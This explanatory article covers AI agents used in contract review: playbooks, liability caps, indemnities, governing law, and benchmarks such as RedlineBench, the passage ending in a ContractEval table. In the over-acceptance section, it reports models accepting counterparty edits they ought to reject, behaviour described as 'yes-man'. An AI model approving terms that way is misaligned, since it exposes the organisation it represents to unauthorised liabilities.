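# AI agents that review and approve contracts: acceptable clauses, unlimited liability and unvalidated jurisdictions

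## How contracts are reviewed, and what an AI agent may be allowed to do

Contract review means reading a proposed agreement before an organisation commits to it, comparing its terms with what the organisation will accept, and asking for changes where they differ. Lawyers have traditionally done most of it by hand. Software companies now sell tools that do part of the work with large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. Workday's *Agentic Contract Review and Redlining Is Here* traces clause-by-clause review of this kind to a 2023 product from Evisort, which Workday later bought.

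Newer products run as agents. An agent takes a contract and an instruction and carries out steps such as opening the document, looking up the company's rules, marking up the text and passing it on, without a person directing each one. PYMNTS's *Legal Departments Move From Testing AI to Governing It* (2026) reports that major law firms and corporate legal departments were routinely using agents to review contracts by August 2026. Some products also negotiate or approve agreements, so an organisation has to decide how much it can safely let them accept on its behalf.

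### Who reviews, and against what

The reviewer doesn't have to be a lawyer. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes a plug-in for commercial contracts. Its documentation, which appears in Lawve AI's *Commercial Counsel Plugin*, divides the work among four groups. Commercial lawyers review supplier agreements and escalate difficult points. Contract managers and paralegals do the first review and sort non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), short contracts in which companies promise to keep each other's information secret. Procurement staff track renewals, and salespeople can check an NDA before taking it to the legal department.

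A negotiation usually begins with one side's standard terms. The other side returns them with redlines, which are proposed changes shown as tracked edits, and the document goes back and forth until both sides accept the text. Many organisations write a playbook so that different reviewers give the same answers. For each recurring clause, it lists the wording the organisation prefers, the alternatives it will tolerate, and the terms the reviewer has no authority to approve. The reviewer escalates those terms, which means passing the decision to a named person who has the authority to make it.

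In a survey by the contract-software company LegalOn, 95% of organisations had gaps in their playbook coverage, according to *How Contract Playbooks Close the Reliability Gap in AI Contract Review* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), an article that LegalOn sponsored. The figure deserves some caution because LegalOn sells playbooks. However, Workday also reports that organisations struggle to write playbooks for all their contract types and to keep them current, and that much of the knowledge is in old contracts and in people's heads. The sponsored article advises starting with the eight most contentious clauses, which include liability, indemnification and data protection but not governing law.

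Vendors are trying to fill the gaps by deriving playbooks from past deals. Anthropic's commercial plug-in starts with a ten-minute setup interview and a request for five to ten recently signed agreements, and Workday is developing a tool to draft playbooks from existing contracts and policy notes. Signed contracts are an imperfect guide because they record what a company conceded under pressure as well as what it wanted.

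A playbook is also written for one party to the contract. A supplier wants its liability low and a customer wants the supplier's liability high, so the same clause can favor one at the other's expense. Anthropic warns in its documentation that nearly every position reverses between a sales playbook and a purchasing playbook.

### The clauses that decide what a contract can cost

A cap is a contractual limit on the amount one party can be made to pay the other. If a software failure costs a customer $3 million and the contract caps the supplier's liability at $500,000, the customer can recover at most $500,000. A customer with three claims could recover up to $1.5 million under a cap of $500,000 per claim, but at most $500,000 in total under an aggregate cap of the same size.

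A carve-out is an exception that takes a kind of loss or claim outside the cap. Contracts commonly carve out fraud so that the cap does not protect a party who commits it. A carve-out can also be so broad that little liability remains capped. Anthropic's *review-contract*, a published set of instructions for reviewing contracts with Claude, gives the example of a carve-out for any breach of a section that contains most of the supplier's obligations.

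An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's specified losses. The usual example in a software contract is an intellectual property indemnity, under which the supplier pays for the defence and any damages if a patent owner sues the customer for using the software. Indemnity clauses also specify who controls the defence and who may agree a settlement. Whether the cap applies to an indemnity depends on the contract, so reviewers have to read the indemnity and liability clauses together.

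The governing law is the legal system used to interpret the contract and decide which of its terms are valid. The forum clause names the court or arbitral tribunal that hears disputes. The two are chosen separately, so a contract can be governed by New York law while its disputes go to a court in London. Both clauses tend to appear near the end, among the routine provisions lawyers call boilerplate, but Bird & Bird's *Boilerplate clauses in English law governed contracts* lists them among the boilerplate with the greatest commercial and legal impact.

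Each legal system has mandatory rules that parties cannot contract out of. Chambers' *Commercial Contracts 2025* (2025) notes that a provision which violates them is often void and unenforceable, and may also lead to fines or damages claims. A liability cap that holds under one law may therefore fail under another, even if the wording is identical. The clause that chooses the governing law can also fail, and Freshfields warns that an unenforceable one may give the parties a false sense of security.

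### Five powers an agent can hold

"Handling" a contract, a term common in product descriptions of AI agents, covers five different powers: to extract, flag, redline, approve and sign. An organisation can grant an agent one of these without granting the next.

An extraction agent pulls facts from the contract, such as the parties, the price, the size of the liability cap and the governing law. If it gets a fact wrong or misses one, the harm comes later, when somebody relies on the entry. Attachments are a common source of error. *Vendor Agreement Review*, a set of instructions from Anthropic's 2026 collection of legal plug-ins, covers contracts that incorporate a separate data-processing agreement through a web link. The model must report that agreement as unread rather than missing, because the linked page contains the actual terms on data.

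Flagging means comparing a clause with the playbook and marking where it differs. The tool described in Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams* labels each clause as standard, fallback, deviation or missing, and shows the contract's wording beside the organisation's position. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's time, but a missed deviation is worse because a busy lawyer may read only the clauses the agent has flagged.

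An agent that can redline writes contract language, so it can introduce a fault that neither party's draft contained or offer a concession that nobody authorised. *Vendor Agreement Review* calls sending the edits "a legal act", because the other side will treat every edit as the company's negotiating position. Both Anthropic and Workday tell their agents to make the smallest change that achieves the purpose, such as replacing "twelve (12)" with "twenty-four (24)". Small edits are easier for the other side to accept and leave more of its drafting in place, but someone still has to check how the new words fit with the old ones.

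An agent approves contract text when it accepts that text on the organisation's behalf, even if the text is only one tracked edit from the customer. The typical mistake is accepting a term that no one with authority would have accepted. Unlike with a missed flag, no later reader is expected to catch this mistake.

Signing executes the finished document and binds the organisation to all of it. An agent allowed to sign can sign the wrong version, name the wrong company in a corporate group, leave out an exhibit or act before the right person has authorised the deal. Anthropic's *Legal* lists a skill that checks entity names, exhibits and signature blocks before signing. A contract with disastrous terms can pass such a check, because the check covers the document's execution and not its terms.

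The line between flagging and approving is the easiest to cross by accident. If a green label sends a contract straight to a signatory who signs everything labelled green, the agent has approved the contract, whatever the step is called in the product's documentation.

### What products do without a person

Most makers describe a person checking the agent's output before a deal is made. Workday's Contract Negotiation Agent compares a whole agreement with the playbook and proposes edits with reasons, and contract staff approve the changes. Ironclad, which sells contract-management software, gives its agents repetitive, lower-risk work and leaves strategic negotiation and nuanced risk assessment to its customers' staff. Anthropic's *Legal* advises that licensed attorneys should review all outputs.

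Anthropic's handling of NDAs is less clear-cut. Its plug-in sorts incoming NDAs into green for standard approval, yellow for review by counsel and red for full legal review. According to the documentation for the commercial version, non-lawyers can run this sorting themselves, the legal department then reads only the NDAs that need it, and green means "route to signature". But the same documentation describes every output as a draft for attorney review and requires explicit confirmation before sending or executing. These statements are hard to reconcile. If a salesperson confirms a green NDA and no lawyer opens it, a person has been involved, but the agent has made the only legal judgement on that text. However, this route covers only one short, fairly uniform type of contract, and the sorting tool does not negotiate.

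Luminance, a British legal-software company, makes the larger claim that its product Autonomous Negotiation, formerly Autopilot, has supported negotiations between AI systems without human involvement since 2023 (Mitchell, 2026, *Luminance opens AI contract tool with clearer reasoning*). Legal Dive reported on an early demonstration in which AI negotiated an entire NDA, and a Luminance director told journalists that signing would be "literally the only part" left for a human. But the same report gives lawyers the final say, so the demonstration is better evidence of what the software can do than of what customers let it do.

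In March 2026 Luminance opened the product to staff outside the legal department, including procurement and sales, with each customer organisation choosing who may run it. Luminance says users can also see the context and past decisions behind each step of a negotiation. However, the software can go beyond the written rules, as Luminance's *Autonomous Negotiation* advertises markups in Microsoft Word "even where formal playbook positions do not yet exist". These markups are redlines, not approvals, but this matters to an organisation that relies on its playbook to limit the agent's authority.

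ZBrain advertises its *Contract Approval Flow Agent* as end-to-end automation for standard or low-risk contracts. The agent's listed functions are validation, checking signatories, routing approvals and collecting electronic signatures, and it uses the customer's delegation-of-authority matrix, a table of who may commit the company to what. Despite the agent's name, a person could still grant the approval. The plainest claim that software approves contracts alone comes from a buyer's guide, Dynamic Business' *Tech Tuesday*, which says AI platforms can "autonomously approve compliant agreements without any human involvement" and recommends LawGeex for approving routine agreements in high volume. The guide's introduction does not explain what makes an agreement compliant, or who decides.

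Together, the makers' descriptions support a narrower claim than the guide's. Software can settle wording with the other side and clear routine agreements for signature. The explicit limits are mostly on the type of contract or its risk level, and the customer sets the rest.

### A published playbook format

Anthropic's legal plug-ins are open source, so anyone can inspect how they represent a playbook. They store it as ordinary prose in a text file. Reed Smith's *Claude Cowork Legal Plugin* describes the original plug-in as essentially a set of system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and workflow maps. A language model can read the playbook, but a conventional program cannot test a contract against it, because the positions are written as sentences rather than as fields with fixed values.

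The *review-contract* instructions take the model through a set order of work. It establishes which side the user is on, loads the organisation's playbook, reads the whole contract, and then examines at least twelve categories of clause. If it finds no playbook it can proceed on general commercial standards, provided that it tells the user so. Each deviation receives one of three ratings, and the instructions illustrate them with examples:

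| Rating | Liability | Governing law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green: acceptable | Cap of 18 months' fees where the standard is 12, for a customer | A well-established commercial jurisdiction close to the preferred one |
| Yellow: negotiate | Cap of 6 months' fees where the standard is 12 | A jurisdiction that is acceptable but not preferred |
| Red: escalate | Uncapped liability, no limitation clause at all, or a broad one-way indemnity with no cap | A problematic jurisdiction with mandatory arbitration |

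*Claude Enters the Legal Market*, by unfilteredbits, gives a sample liability position for the plug-in: a mutual cap at 12 months' fees is standard, anything from 6 to 24 months is acceptable, and unlimited liability is escalated. Applying these figures requires knowing whether the company is the customer or the supplier, because an 18-month cap that is rated green for a customer would be worse than the standard for a supplier.

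The governing-law column is much looser. The instructions don't define "close", "acceptable" or "problematic", so the model decides what they mean unless the organisation supplies a list. The red example also combines a problematic law with arbitration, so a problematic law with ordinary courts matches none of the three examples.

*Vendor Agreement Review* goes further on both subjects. On liability, it has the model report four things separately: whether the cap covers all damages or only direct ones, the exact words that fix the amount, what the carve-outs leave under the cap, and the playbook's position on each of these. It explains that a $100,000 cap gives little protection if the claims that usually arise all fall outside it. On governing law, it notes that the playbook applies a single preference everywhere, and it lists topics on which laws diverge. For example, California does not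 enforce non-compete clauses, and some US states void an indemnity for a party's own negligence. Each entry is tagged as needing verification. The model must also warn the lawyer that its analysis may not hold under a different governing law.

Other vendors' governing-law rules set out which law the customer prefers. Ironclad shows customers how to write one either as the literal clause choosing Delaware law or as an instruction to always propose Delaware law. The setup process in Plexus' *Designing effective playbooks* prompts the customer for acceptable alternatives and for exceptions by counterparty or deal type. The software then flags and escalates any law that is not Australian. A training example in Panaversity's *The Negotiation Playbook* names Pakistani law as primary, English law for British clients and the law of the Dubai International Financial Centre for expansion in the Gulf.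 None of these rules records whether a lawyer has checked that the playbook's other positions work under the laws it names.

### An invented contract and its playbook

The following contract, its parties and its playbook are invented. A supplier of payroll software charges a customer $200,000 a year. The customer edited the supplier's standard terms, and the supplier's AI agent now has to decide whether to approve the result, in which five provisions matter.

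| Clause | Invented text | Customer's edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Confidential Information" means all non-public information that one party discloses to the other, including Customer Data. | None |
| 9 | The Supplier shall indemnify the Customer against all losses arising from (a) any third-party claim that the Software infringes intellectual-property rights, or (b) any breach of confidentiality by the Supplier. | Added (b) |
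| 12.1 | The Supplier's total liability shall not exceed the fees paid in the 12 months before the claim arose. | None |
| 12.2 | Clause 12.1 does not apply to clause 9. | None |
| 18 | German law governs this Agreement. | Replaced "English" with "German" |

The supplier's playbook, also invented, contains three positions:

- A cap of up to 24 months' fees in total, which is $400,000 at this price, is acceptable.
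- Uncapped liability is acceptable only for death or injury, fraud, and third-party intellectual-property claims.
- The validated laws are those of England and New York. A law counts as validated when a qualified lawyer has checked the playbook under it, for a stated type of contract and a stated period.

The agent may approve a contract that meets all three positions. It must escalate any other contract to a named person at the supplier.

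## What makes a clause acceptable

When a reviewer calls a clause acceptable, the word can stand for any of four judgements:

- The clause is enforceable, meaning that a court would give effect to it.
- It matches the playbook, meaning that it falls within the positions the organisation has written down.
- It is worth accepting in this deal, meaning that the organisation does better by signing with the clause than by holding out or walking away.
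- The reviewer has authority to accept it, meaning that the organisation has given that person or agent the power to do so.

Most clauses in an ordinary contract pass all four tests, so the single word "acceptable" is usually enough. Each of the invented clauses below passes one test and fails another. They use the payroll supplier and playbook from the previous section.

| Invented clause | Passes | Fails |
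| --- | --- | --- |
| "The Supplier's liability under this Agreement is unlimited." | Enforceability: a company can ordinarily promise to pay in full for harm it causes | Playbook match: the supplier accepts uncapped liability for only three kinds of claim |
| "The Supplier's total liability, including for its own fraud, shall not exceed the fees paid in the last 12 months." | Playbook match: the cap is below 24 months' fees | Enforceability, wherever the law forbids a party to limit liability for its own fraud |
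| "The Supplier's total liability shall not exceed $500,000, and the Customer shall subscribe for five years." | Worth accepting: the supplier secures $1 million in fees for $100,000 of extra liability | Authority: the agent must escalate any cap above $400,000 |
| "The Customer may renew for ten years at half the current price." | Authority: the agent may approve any contract that meets the playbook's three positions, and none of them concerns price | Worth accepting: the supplier gives up $100,000 a year |

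The supplier meant to let the agent approve safe contracts, but the renewal clause shows that it let the agent approve anything the playbook doesn't mention. The supplier could fix this mistake by requiring escalation whenever the customer adds a term on which the playbook has no position.

### Why an agent should report them separately

Deciding whether a clause matches the playbook and deciding whether the reviewer has authority to accept it require different evidence. A lawyer can check the match in a minute by comparing the two texts. Authority depends on who is reviewing and how large the deal is. A contract manager who may commit the company to $100,000 can't approve a $200,000 payroll contract, even if every clause matches the playbook. The head of the legal department may be free to accept a clause that the playbook rejects.

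An agent can only predict whether a clause is enforceable, because only a court can finally decide. For this reason, the legal experts who labelled *AGB-DE* (2024), a collection of clauses from German consumer contracts, marked a clause "potentially void" if they thought a consumer living in Germany could successfully challenge it. Enforceability can also depend on whether both parties are businesses, and it can change over time. A payment deadline that was reasonable in the 1970s, when letters and bank transfers took days, may be unreasonable now.

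Whether a clause is worth accepting depends on facts outside the contract. Ivo (2026), which sells contract-review software, points out in its announcement of Review 2.0 that a liability cap suited to a low-risk supplier agreement may be unacceptable in a strategic partnership lasting several years. It also criticises playbooks for recording how a team negotiated at one moment, regardless of what the current deal is worth. Ivo was advertising a feature that takes such context into account, but the criticism is sound, because an agent given only the contract and the playbook has no information about whether the customer has another supplier available.

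The remedy also depends on the problem. A clause that may be unenforceable needs a lawyer who knows the governing law, while one outside the playbook may need only a redline. If the doubt is about the value of the deal, whoever runs that part of the business should decide. A single red label gives none of these people a reason to look at the clause. It is more dangerous to use a single green label, because readers may assume that a clause that passed a text comparison is also enforceable and commercially sensible.

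An agent should therefore report separately on whether each clause matches the playbook, is enforceable, is within the agent's authority to approve, and is worth accepting, and it should be allowed to answer "not assessed" to any of these. In the payroll contract, clause 12.1 caps the supplier's liability at 12 months' fees. The clause matches the playbook and the customer didn't change it, so a tool that gives each clause a single label would probably mark it acceptable. But the customer replaced English law with German law in clause 18, and no lawyer has checked the playbook under German law. The agent should report that clause 12.1 matches the playbook but that its enforceability is unknown. It should also report that the choice of law in clause 18 is outside both the playbook and the agent's authority. It can't tell whether the deal is worth having under German law, because that depends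 on whether the customer would sign without that change.

### RedlineBench

In June 2026, micro1 and Crosby, a New York law firm built around AI, released RedlineBench. The test measures how well language models negotiate software contracts by the standards of experienced lawyers.

The test simulates three deals between AgentCo, a young company with an AI product for HR departments, and a much larger customer. One deal starts from the customer's template and another from AgentCo's. In the third, the contract is about ten times larger, AgentCo has been told that it must win, and the customer has sent a services agreement that AgentCo has to adapt to software.

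Each negotiation has four turns, alternating between the two sides. Lawyers played each turn by redlining the contract, and wrote criteria for the decisions they thought most important. Several lawyers worked independently on each deal, which reduces the influence of any one person's preferences. A model taking a turn received the contract as the lawyers had left it, a description of the deal and its own side's playbook, but not the other side's. It then edited the Word document, and a panel of three language models decided by majority vote whether the edits met each criterion. The overall score weights the 12 combinations of deal and turn equally.

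| Model | Overall score | Opening turn | As supplier | As customer | Redlines per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 48.2% | 52.9% | 27.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 43.2% | 51.3% | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 43.0% | 47.3% | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 40.3% | 48.7% | 10.8 |

Every model did worst on the opening turn, when the contract had no edits and the model had to decide what to change. Scores on the later turns ranged from 50.0% to 58.8%. A company's agent faces the harder opening task whenever the other side sends a contract on its own template. The models also scored lower as the supplier, which had less bargaining power and more reason to fear losing the deal.

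The lawyers' edits were also shorter, averaging 101 characters against 318 to 518 for the models, which more often replaced large parts of a paragraph. Anthropic and Workday instruct their agents to make the smallest change that works (see the previous section), and these results suggest that models don't do so by default.

### Over-acceptance

After the other side made edits, some criteria required the model to accept an edit and others required it to reject one. Models passed 80–99% of the acceptance criteria but only 6–50% of the rejection criteria, even though each model had its own side's playbook to consult. The gap was larger in the must-win deal, which gave models a reason to be agreeable, but it also appeared in the two deals without any such instruction.

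micro1 describes this as "yes-man" behaviour and suggests that models don't understand the commercial stakes of the terms they accept. The results also fit a simpler explanation. An edit stays in the contract unless somebody removes it, so a model that did nothing would pass every criterion for acceptance and fail every criterion for rejection. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap and made the fewest redlines, at 10.8 per task, while GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap and made nearly as many as the lawyers' 29.5. Some of the bias may therefore be a failure to notice problems rather than a readiness to agree. The published scores can't separate the two.

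Either cause is serious in an agent that can approve contracts. On the second turn of the must-win deal, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 98% of the acceptance criteria but only 6.6% of the rejection criteria. Suppose a customer makes 100 edits, the supplier should refuse half of them, and failing a rejection criterion means accepting the edit. At those rates, the agent would accept 49 of the good edits and about 47 of the bad ones. Its approval would give the supplier almost no information, because the chance that an edit is bad would fall only from 50% before the review to 49% after the agent accepts it.

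High scores elsewhere in the test can hide this bias. All four models scored above 80% in RedlineBench's "deal-closing orientation" category, far above their results on legal correctness or negotiation. According to micro1, the bias explains those high scores, because many of the category's criteria reward a model for leaving an edit in place. A company that chose an agent for its ability to close deals could therefore get the one that objects least.

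The customer made two edits to the payroll contract, and the supplier's agent should not accept either on its own authority. An agent that approves any edit it finds no fault with would be badly suited to this contract. It would be safer to require the agent to give a positive reason for each acceptance, such as the playbook position that permits the edit, and to escalate the contract when it can't. RedlineBench only let models accept or reject, so it doesn't show how they would behave if they could escalate.

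In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate a catering supply contract and then carry it out over several weeks of changing prices, spoilage and delivery losses. The researchers valued each contract by what both parties could expect to gain if they kept to it, so the measure didn't depend on a lawyer's opinion. When conditions were predictable, the models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of the nine pairings of models did so, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better.

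The paper includes a negotiator of this kind, which starts with a high target and lowers it as the deadline approaches. It accepts an offer only if its estimate of the offer's value meets the current target, and the target never drops below the value of no deal. A company could give its approval agent a similar floor. But catering contracts with calculable profits are much simpler than liability and indemnity clauses, whose cost depends on events that may never happen.

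### How far to trust the scores

Crosby has a commercial interest in these results. Stanford CodeX's *Crosby* describes a business in which software agents and lawyers together review, redline and negotiate contracts, so a finding that models still need lawyers is good advertising for it. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026), Crosby charges fixed fees, has raised over $85 million and is building its own agents. Crosby and OpenAI, whose model ranked first, are also jointly funding two research fellows. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and the acceptance bias reflects badly on OpenAI's model as well as the others.

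The simulation is limited because all three deals involve the same small supplier and the same kind of product, and nobody lost money on a bad clause. Claude Fable 5's score comes from one run because access to it was cut off, while the other scores are averages of three runs. The paper also doesn't report how a lawyer who had not written the criteria would score, so it is unclear how far below human performance 50.5% is.

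Scoring by criteria can be unreliable too. *JudgmentBench* asked practising attorneys to assess AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, deliberately prepared at three levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers side by side, their choices had a rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When they scored the answers against a rubric, the correlation fell to 0.150. The six-point difference between the best and worst overall scores in RedlineBench is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. The gap between accepting and rejecting is much wider, and it appeared in every model.

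Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, compares lawyers with two AI tools on 20 redlining questions, using 69 separate checks to mark the answers. The lawyers passed 79.7% of the checks and vLex's Vincent AI passed 53.6%. The report gives two figures for Harvey Assistant, 65.0% in its main table and 59.4% in its discussion, and Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* repeats the higher one. When a question asked for several changes to one clause, the tools tended to insert the standard text whole instead of adapting the existing clause to it.

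The test used the products' general assistants rather than their dedicated redlining features, so even in 2025 the result may have understated what they could do. A later edition, in Vals AI's *Industry Reports*, covers 200 legal research questions and doesn't update the redlining result.

### A classifier for industrial contracts

Unlike RedlineBench, which relies on invented deals, *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues, 2025) uses real ones. The researchers, from New York University and the utility Con Edison, built a program that classifies revisions to the utility's standard terms as acceptable or unacceptable.

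The researchers had little labelled data. Con Edison supplied 24 examples, six acceptable and six unacceptable revisions for each of two provisions, and 20 contracts it had already negotiated. In those contracts, the researchers counted a revised provision as unacceptable if negotiators had edited it, and as acceptable if it differed from the template but had no edits. This produced a total of 287 acceptable and 143 unacceptable revisions.

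These labels record what negotiators did, and they combine the four judgements that an agent should keep separate. A negotiator might have edited a clause because it was unenforceable, because it broke company policy or because the deal didn't justify it. A negotiator short of time might also have left a bad clause unchanged.

Because 430 revisions were too few to train on, the researchers had a language model write about 27,000 more in the same style. Their classifier turns each revision into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, assigns it to one of eight groups of similar revisions, and applies a separate statistical model to each group. They compared it with Llama, a general-purpose language model that received similar past revisions as examples but no special training. Tested on the 430 real revisions, the two gave the results below. The last two columns don't appear in the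 paper but follow approximately from its accuracy and F1 scores. (F1 combines the share of "acceptable" verdicts that were right with the share of acceptable revisions that the program recognised.)

| Program | Accuracy | F1 | Unacceptable revisions it passed, of 143 | Acceptable revisions it flagged, of 287 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 65.7% | 0.682 | About 20 | About 130 |
| Trained classifier | 84.7% | 0.889 | About 43 | About 23 |

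Llama's accuracy is poor, since a program that called every revision acceptable would have scored 66.7%. But most of its mistakes were rejections of acceptable revisions. The trained classifier made fewer than half as many mistakes overall, but it passed roughly 30% of the unacceptable revisions, about twice as many as Llama did. The classifier is clearly better for directing a lawyer's attention but would be worse as an approver, a difference that accuracy alone would not reveal. Llama's results also show that language models don't always over-accept.

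The classifier calculates the probability that each revision is acceptable. Con Edison could make it stricter by requiring a higher probability before it accepts a revision, but this would cause more false alarms. Topollai and colleagues found that the classifier had low confidence in most of the cases it got wrong, and they propose sending uncertain cases to an expert. However, the test may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the researchers also used real revisions as models for the synthetic ones and to filter them.

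Three-quarters of the 143 unacceptable revisions fell under a handful of provisions, notably indemnification, time of performance and insurance, while acceptable revisions were spread more evenly. A company can use a pattern like this to decide where lawyers should read most closely, but it can't safely ignore the other provisions, which contained about 36 unacceptable revisions. A count of revisions also doesn't show how much each could cost.

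The classifier also performs poorly on changes to numbers, such as a higher budget or a later deadline, and it has no information about who the other party is. Both weaknesses matter in the payroll contract. The supplier's playbook allows a cap of 24 months' fees but not one of 36 months, and the two clauses could differ by a single word.

The same system can rewrite clauses it classifies as unacceptable. After training, up to 81.9% of its rewrites counted as successful. But the system's own classifier both supplied the training signal and determined which rewrites succeeded, so the figure mainly shows that the system learned to produce rewrites that its classifier accepts.

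### Whether acceptability is only a matter of taste

RedlineBench and the Vals study both judge software by standards that lawyers wrote. If lawyers disagree, a model might score low only because its choices differ from the preferences of the people who wrote the criteria.

Lawyers disagree when they review contracts. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) measured how consistently reviewers identified issues in contracts, using Cronbach's alpha, on which 1 means complete consistency. Senior lawyers were the least consistent, scoring 0.72, compared with 0.77 for junior lawyers and 1.0 for staff at outsourcing companies. In a test reported in a press release from Ivo (2026), three attorneys graded reviews of 19 contracts without knowing who had done them. They gave an experienced lawyer from a large US firm only 4.56 out of 10, and Ivo's own product 4.52.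 A vendor's press release is weak evidence about its own product, but the lawyer's low score is easier to believe because it didn't help Ivo's sales.

RedlineBench tests the objection more directly, because several lawyers independently handled the same deals. micro1 grouped criteria that pushed the same part of the contract in the same direction, then measured how often the lawyers converged on each point and how much weight they gave it. Agreement was strongest on the opening turn, when several lawyers singled out the fees clause in one deal and the limitation of liability in another. Agreement weakened later, as the lawyers made different choices about what to concede. In one deal, they negotiated the service-level commitments heavily but disagreed about whether those commitments were central.

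The models' scores gradually fell to between 30% and 40% as agreement among the lawyers rose. Timing may explain part of the drop, since the lawyers agreed most on the opening turn, when the models had no earlier edits to help them find the issues. Even so, individual lawyers' preferences alone can't explain the low scores, because the models would then have scored highest where the lawyers agreed most.

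The objection is strongest when the question is whether a clause is worth accepting. Playbook match and authority depend on what the organisation has decided, and a court ultimately decides enforceability, so a lawyer's preferences don't settle any of these. RedlineBench also measured agreement about which clauses matter and which way to push them, and lawyers can agree on both but disagree about how far to push. Most lawyers acting for the payroll supplier would want a low liability cap. Whether the supplier can accept a cap of 24 months' fees depends on its finances and insurance, and its managers have to make that decision before an agent can apply it.

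## Finding a clause, and noticing that one is missing

Before an agent can apply a rule about a clause, it has to find the clause, read its numbers and conditions, and confirm that nothing relevant is missing or hidden elsewhere. The payroll supplier accepts a cap of up to 24 months' fees in total. To apply that position, the agent must find clause 12.1 and read that the limit is 12 months' fees and covers total liability rather than each claim.

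The supplier's second position allows uncapped liability for only three kinds of claim. The agent can confirm that a contract meets this position only by checking that no provision removes the cap for any other kind.

### Why absence is the hardest to establish

An agent that reports a 12-month cap can quote clause 12.1, and a lawyer can check the quotation in seconds. A report that there is no cap takes longer to check because there is no clause to quote. The lawyer has to read the whole contract and any documents it incorporates, since a cap may be a single sentence in a pricing schedule or under a heading such as "General".

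Deciding what counts as an answer is also difficult. A model can overlook the right text or accept text on a related subject. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) gives examples from ContractNLI, a set of NDAs used to test whether a model can tell if a statement follows from the contract, contradicts it or is not mentioned. One contract bars the parties from using confidential information without the buyers' written consent. Alibaba's Qwen model recognised this restriction under one test condition but answered "not mentioned" under another. A different contract limits how the recipient may use information, and the statement to check is that the recipient gains no rights in it. "Not mentioned" is correct here, because a limit on use doesn't settle who holds the rights.

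A missing clause can also decide the outcome. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tests whether models can tell which of 58 scenarios are covered by ten insurance contracts. Some of the contracts have no exclusion for drugs or alcohol, so the standard death benefit is still payable when either is involved. A model that assumed the usual exclusion would wrongly deny the claim. Across all the scenarios, accuracy ranged from 65.2% for Gemini 3 to 87.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

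Language models may be particularly weak at noticing missing text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. Three of the models also had to find inserted lines, and they scored 56.9% lower on average when looking for omissions. The researchers suggest that attention, the mechanism these models use to relate pieces of text to one another, cannot act on text that is absent. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports that explanation. The test used poems, number sequences and code changes rather than contracts, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

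The models in AbsenceBench at least had the original for comparison. The payroll supplier also has the original, because the customer edited the supplier's template, so an ordinary document-comparison program can find every deletion. If the customer had sent its own template, there would be no original, and the agent would have to determine which clauses the contract should contain.

### Precision, recall and F1

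Suppose a tool searches 100 contracts for two clauses. A governing-law clause appears in 90 of them, and a clause that makes some liability uncapped appears in 10.

| Clause | Present | Found | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governing law | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uncapped liability | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 50% | 40% | 44% |
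| Both, pooled | 100 | 94 | 4 | 6 | 96% | 94% | 95% |

Precision is the share of the tool's findings that are correct. For uncapped liability the tool reported eight clauses and four were real, so its precision is 4/8, or 50%. Recall is the share of real clauses that the tool found, here 4/10, or 40%. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × found ÷ (2 × found + false alarms + missed) = 8 ÷ (8 + 4 + 6) = 44%

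The pooled F1 is 95%, although the tool missed six of the ten clauses that could cost the supplier most. Pooling gives the common clause nine times the weight of the rare one. Averaging the two F1 scores gives 72%, which is a better summary but still doesn't show that the tool missed most of the rare clauses.

Accuracy is even less informative, as in the Con Edison test. The tool gives the right answer on uncapped liability for 90 of the 100 contracts, but so does a program that always answers "no". The same problem arises in CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, which many researchers use to test clause-finding. It contains 510 commercial contracts from US securities filings, in which law students supervised by experienced lawyers marked 41 categories of clause. Most of the yes-or-no questions drawn from it have the answer "no", so *Thomson* (2026) averages the F1 scores for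 "yes" and "no", which doesn't reward a model for always giving the more common answer.

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, an early study from January 2024, shows why researchers should also score whether a model found the right text. A version of GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.87 at deciding whether ten procurement contracts met a checklist, level with staff at outsourcing companies. It scored 0.69 at locating the text behind those decisions, while the outsourced staff scored 0.77. The models are long out of date, but the study's design is still a useful warning. The researchers told GPT-4 to mark a requirement "Not met" whenever it found no relevant sentence, so a failed search and a real gap produced the same answer.

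### ContractEval

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on the 102 contracts in CUAD's test set. For each of the 41 categories, a model received the whole contract and a question, such as which state's or country's law governs it. The model had to copy out the sentences that answered the question or reply "no related clause". About 70% of the questions had no answer in the contract.

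When calculating F1, the researchers counted a clause as found only if the model's quotation covered the whole passage that the annotators had marked. Quoting too much did not lower this score, so the researchers measured overlap separately with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different words that two passages share divided by the number of different words in either. If the marked passage has 20 different words and a model quotes those plus 20 others, the similarity is 0.5. The researchers also counted how often a model answered "no related clause" when the contract contained one.

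| Model | F1 | Overlap | False "no related clause" | Quoted text when no clause existed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.644 | 0.435 | 7.2% | Roughly 20% |
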